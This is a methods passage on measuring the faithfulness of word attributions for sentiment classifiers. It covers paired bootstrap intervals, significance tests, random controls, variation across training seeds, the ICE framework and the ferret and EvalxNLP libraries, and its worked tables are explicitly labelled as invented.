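A negative $d_i$ favours A. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for comparing two language models on the same test questions, and the reasoning carries over. Some reviews are easy to overturn whichever method picks the words, and subtracting within a review removes that shared variation. If the two methods' scores vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example puts this reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

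Some researchers already do this when they test image attributions. *CASE* (2025) applies a paired t-test to the drops in confidence after removing the top 5% of each image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports 95% intervals for its scores on 565 test images and marks every method that does not differ significantly from the best one.

### Ten invented reviews

The table shows invented log ratios for two methods. For each review, the random column gives the average log ratio over 100 random sets of words, each the same size as the set the methods removed.

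| Review | Method A | Method B | Random | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.04 | +0.12 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| 4 | −5.10 | −0.70 | −0.30 | −4.40 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| 6 | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.11 | +0.18 |
| 7 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| 8 | −4.60 | −0.90 | −0.45 | −3.70 |
| 9 | −0.24 | −0.39 | −0.08 | +0.15 |
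| 10 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Mean | −1.13 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
| Median | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.09 | +0.12 |

A is far ahead on the log-odds score, but its whole lead comes from reviews 4 and 8, where the probability fell sharply. B did better on the other eight reviews, and the median difference favours B.

A bootstrap interval shows how fragile A's lead is. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, gives the steps for comparing any two systems. Applied to the log-odds score, they are:

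1. Draw $n$ reviews at random from the $n$ in the sample, putting each one back, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean difference between the methods on this resample.
3. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Here the bootstrap interval runs from about −1.92 to +0.14. About 11% of the resamples contain neither review 4 nor review 8, and B wins in all of them. The usual t interval runs from −1.97 to +0.56. Its upper end makes little sense, because B's largest lead on any review is 0.18. The t interval is always symmetric, while the bootstrap interval extends further on the side with the long tail. For skewed data, Bestgen recommends a corrected bootstrap interval called BCa, which adjusts both ends for bias and skew.

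Significance tests don't show that A is better either. The Fisher–Pitman test flips the sign of each difference at random and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. This happens in exactly half of the possible flips, those where the two large differences have the same sign, so $p$ = 0.50. The sign test counts only how many reviews each method wins, and B's eight wins out of ten give $p$ = 0.11. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size but otherwise ignores their magnitudes, as *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) explains. The ranks favour B by 36 to 19, which is also far from significant. The Wilcoxon test needs extra care with log ratios because, according to *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), its null hypothesis is that the differences are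 symmetric around zero, so a lopsided distribution can lead to a rejection even if its mean is zero.

More reviews would reduce the sampling error, but if the pattern held, the mean and median would still favour different methods. With 500 reviews, fifty like each of these ten, the interval for the mean would be about −0.85 to −0.56 and the median would stay at +0.12 in practically every resample, so both results would be well beyond chance. Deleting A's top words overturns a fifth of the predictions, while deleting B's lowers the probability slightly more on the rest. Which of these matters depends on what the attribution is for, so it is best to choose the main summary before seeing the results and to report the other beside it.

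### How far to trust the bootstrap

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean when the sample is large and the scores have finite variance, and with 500 reviews like those above the two kinds of interval would be nearly the same. The bootstrap is more useful for medians, which have no equally simple formula, but *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) shows that it works badly for them in small samples. With the ten invented reviews, the interval for the median runs from −1.80 to +0.15, because when a resample draws the two collapsed reviews five times in total, its median falls halfway to their scores.

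The bootstrap also can't show a collapse that the sample doesn't contain. If one review in 100 collapses, about 13% of samples of 200 reviews will include none, and their intervals will be too narrow. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use, because two people who analyse the same data should not get different answers. The resampling takes little compute because the classifier doesn't have to be run again.

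### Random controls with the same number of words

A random control removes as many words as the attribution did, in the same way, but picks them by lot. Many papers include a random row for comparison, but repeating the draw for each review also gives a test. If $\ell_i$ is the log ratio for the attribution's words and $\ell_i^{(r)}$ the one for the $r$th of $M$ random sets, then

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{r : \ell_i^{(r)} \le \ell_i\}}{M+1}$$

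estimates how often a random choice would do at least as well on that review.

In the invented example, A's mean is eight times the control's, but on reviews 5 and 10 its words lowered the probability less than random words did on average. B beat the control on all ten reviews. We can't choose between A and B from these comparisons with the control, because that requires the paired difference between A and B.

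Removing fifty random sets of words from each of 500 reviews takes 25,000 runs of the classifier. The same runs can serve as the control for every attribution method if all the methods remove the same number of words from each review. If one method removes fewer words because it skips those with negative scores, its random sets must be smaller too.

Short sentences limit what this test can detect. In the seven-word running example, 20% of the words is one word, so there are only seven possible sets. Even the best attribution ties with one random set in seven, so $p_i$ can't fall much below 0.14 however many sets one draws. The median SST-2 sentence has thousands of possible sets, so ties are rare.

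### Repeating over training seeds

A bootstrap over reviews describes only one trained classifier. A claim about BERT in general requires testing several classifiers, fine-tuned with different random seeds. In an invented example, five seeds give mean differences between two methods of −0.20, −0.15, +0.05, −0.25 and −0.10. The mean of these is −0.13, and a 95% t interval over the five runs goes from −0.27 to +0.01. Because this interval includes zero, the results would not show that the first method is better for classifiers trained this way, even though each classifier's own interval might exclude zero if the sample of reviews is large.

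Five scores for the same review are not independent observations. In Miller's example of a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and one can resample whole reviews, with their scores from all five seeds, in the same way. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements paired and clustered comparisons for language model tests. Resampling reviews still treats the five classifiers as fixed, so the spread between seeds needs to be reported separately.

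Bestgen shows that the choice of random seed can change whether a difference between systems is significant, though he studied performance scores and not attributions. He compared versions of a system that rates the intensity of emotion in tweets, repeating a ten-fold cross-validation with twenty seeds. For tweets expressing joy, three of the six comparisons were significant with every seed. The other three were significant with only three, five and seven of the twenty seeds, so a researcher who used one seed could have reported either conclusion for them. Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, add another source of variation, which researchers can measure by rerunning the method on an unchanged classifier.

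### The ICE framework

In *ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), Basu and Chakraborty (2026) build an evaluation around random controls and more than one way of removing words. Unlike the log-odds test, theirs keeps the top 20% of tokens and alters the rest, so it tests sufficiency. Its score, normalized score retention (NSR), is Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency without the limits at 0 and 1. Basu and Chakraborty also calculate NSR for random token sets of the same size, and the win rate is the share of these sets that score lower than the attribution's set. They call an average win rate above 60% faithful, 55–60% weakly faithful, 50–55% near-random, and anything lower anti-faithful.

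Their two main methods of removal are deletion and retrieval infill, which replaces the removed tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out those that give away a label. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty input scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 under deletion, for an NSR of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Under infill it gives 0.61, for an NSR of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

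The main experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two attribution methods, attention and gradients. The English datasets are SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News, with 500 examples each and 50 random sets per example. The test was also run on sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. The table gives the win rates of attention on the two English sentiment datasets.

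| Model | SST-2, deletion (%) | SST-2, infill (%) | IMDB, deletion (%) | IMDB, infill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

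Across all four English datasets and both attribution methods, the win rate under deletion was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations. Of those 18, 14 used gradients and nine were on sentiment data. In some SST-2 sentences, the gradients ranked "a" first and gave the adjectives little or no weight. But half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and many of those may not differ from chance, since the published interval for a win rate of 34.2% extends 5.5 points either way. Ties also count as losses, which pushes the win rate of a purely random attribution below 50% on very short texts.

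Changing the removal method moved attention's win rate across the 55% line in 5 of 28 combinations, three of them on sentiment data. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under infill. Some of the changes were much smaller, such as LFM2's from 57.0% to 51.1% on AG News. A paired interval for each change would show which ones exceed sampling error. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal methods and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty.

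In the other languages, attention's win rates ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%. The lowest was for DeepSeek in German under infill, compared with 43.2% under deletion. Some of these figures are hard to rely on. For GPT-2's attention in French under deletion, the main results give 15.8%, but a check on different values of k gives 49.0% at the same k of 20%. Win rates also varied with the prompt. Across five wordings of the SST-2 prompt, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%, a wider range than changing the removal method produced on that dataset.

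A smaller experiment used BERT, which is closer to the classifiers in most removal tests. It counted the reviews on which each method significantly beat random tokens, using 100 random sets and a correction for testing many reviews at once. On SST-2, LIME did so for 11.4% of 500 reviews, while integrated gradients, attention and gradients did so for none. On IMDB, gradients did so for 57.4% and attention for 33.2%, while LIME and integrated gradients did so for none.

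The zeros may come from the test itself. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101. If the correction covers all 500 reviews together, no review can pass unless at least 50 do. A method could beat all 100 random sets on 49 reviews and still score 0%. Using several thousand random sets, or a single test of the average over all reviews, would avoid this.

### What ferret and EvalxNLP calculate

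*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) is a Python library that runs and scores attributions for transformer classifiers. It includes LIME, a version of SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, the last two with or without multiplication by the input. To measure faithfulness, it calculates comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over k from 10% to 100%, and the attribution's rank correlation with leave-one-out scores. Three other measures compare the attribution with words that people marked.

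The ferret library excludes tokens with negative scores before removing any words. In its demonstration on "Great movie for a great nap!", integrated gradients times input gave every token a negative score, so there was nothing to remove. The results were 0.00 for comprehensiveness and 1.00 for sufficiency. The sufficiency score can't be a measured fall in probability, because the classifier gave the class a probability of only 0.92 to begin with. Both scores look like fixed values for an empty list of words, but Attanasio and colleagues treat them as evidence against integrated gradients times input. They also name SHAP the best explainer for this sentence and the most faithful on average across ten hate speech examples, which are far too few to separate it from a close rival.

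*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers eight attribution methods and replaces ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency with the soft versions from Zhao and Aletras. Two other scores measure the area under an accuracy curve as the top-ranked tokens are masked, one of them over only the first 20%. The library also measures how concentrated an attribution is, which reflects simplicity rather than faithfulness. It rescales each text's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The average rescaled score can still differ between methods, so the share of text retained in the soft tests still depends on the attribution, a weakness that Huang and Chan found.

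The direction of several scores needs checking before use. EvalxNLP's documentation page *Evaluation Metrics* marks soft sufficiency as "lower is better", but the formula it gives produces higher values when the prediction is preserved. For both area scores, the page describes higher values as better in one sentence and lower values as better in another. The formulas imply that lower is better, since accuracy should fall quickly.

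Neither paper describes a log-odds score, a random control or a confidence interval. Ferret's documentation mentions standard deviations next to the averages over a sample, but these show how much scores vary between reviews, not how certain the average is, and they can't replace paired differences. Either library can still generate the attributions, but the user has to save a score for every review and add the random control and confidence interval.

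### What others need to repeat the test

Publishing every review's score, not only the averages, lets others calculate paired differences against their own methods. The table lists the settings they also need, with entries from an invented study.

| Item | Example of a sufficient statement |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Five BERT classifiers fine-tuned on SST-2 with seeds 1 to 5; model files public |
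| Sample | All 1,821 test sentences, none shortened |
| Unit | Words, each scored by the sum of its tokens; punctuation and special tokens excluded |
| Ranking rule | Signed scores for the predicted class, highest first, computed once on the full text |
| k | 20% of words, rounded up; 4.1 words removed on average |
| Removal method | Mask token in place of every token of the word; attention mask unchanged |
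| Attribution baseline | Mask token embeddings; 50 steps for integrated gradients |
| Control | 100 random sets per sentence with the same number of words |
| Interval | 95% paired bootstrap for the mean and median, 10,000 resamples of whole sentences; results for each seed listed separately |
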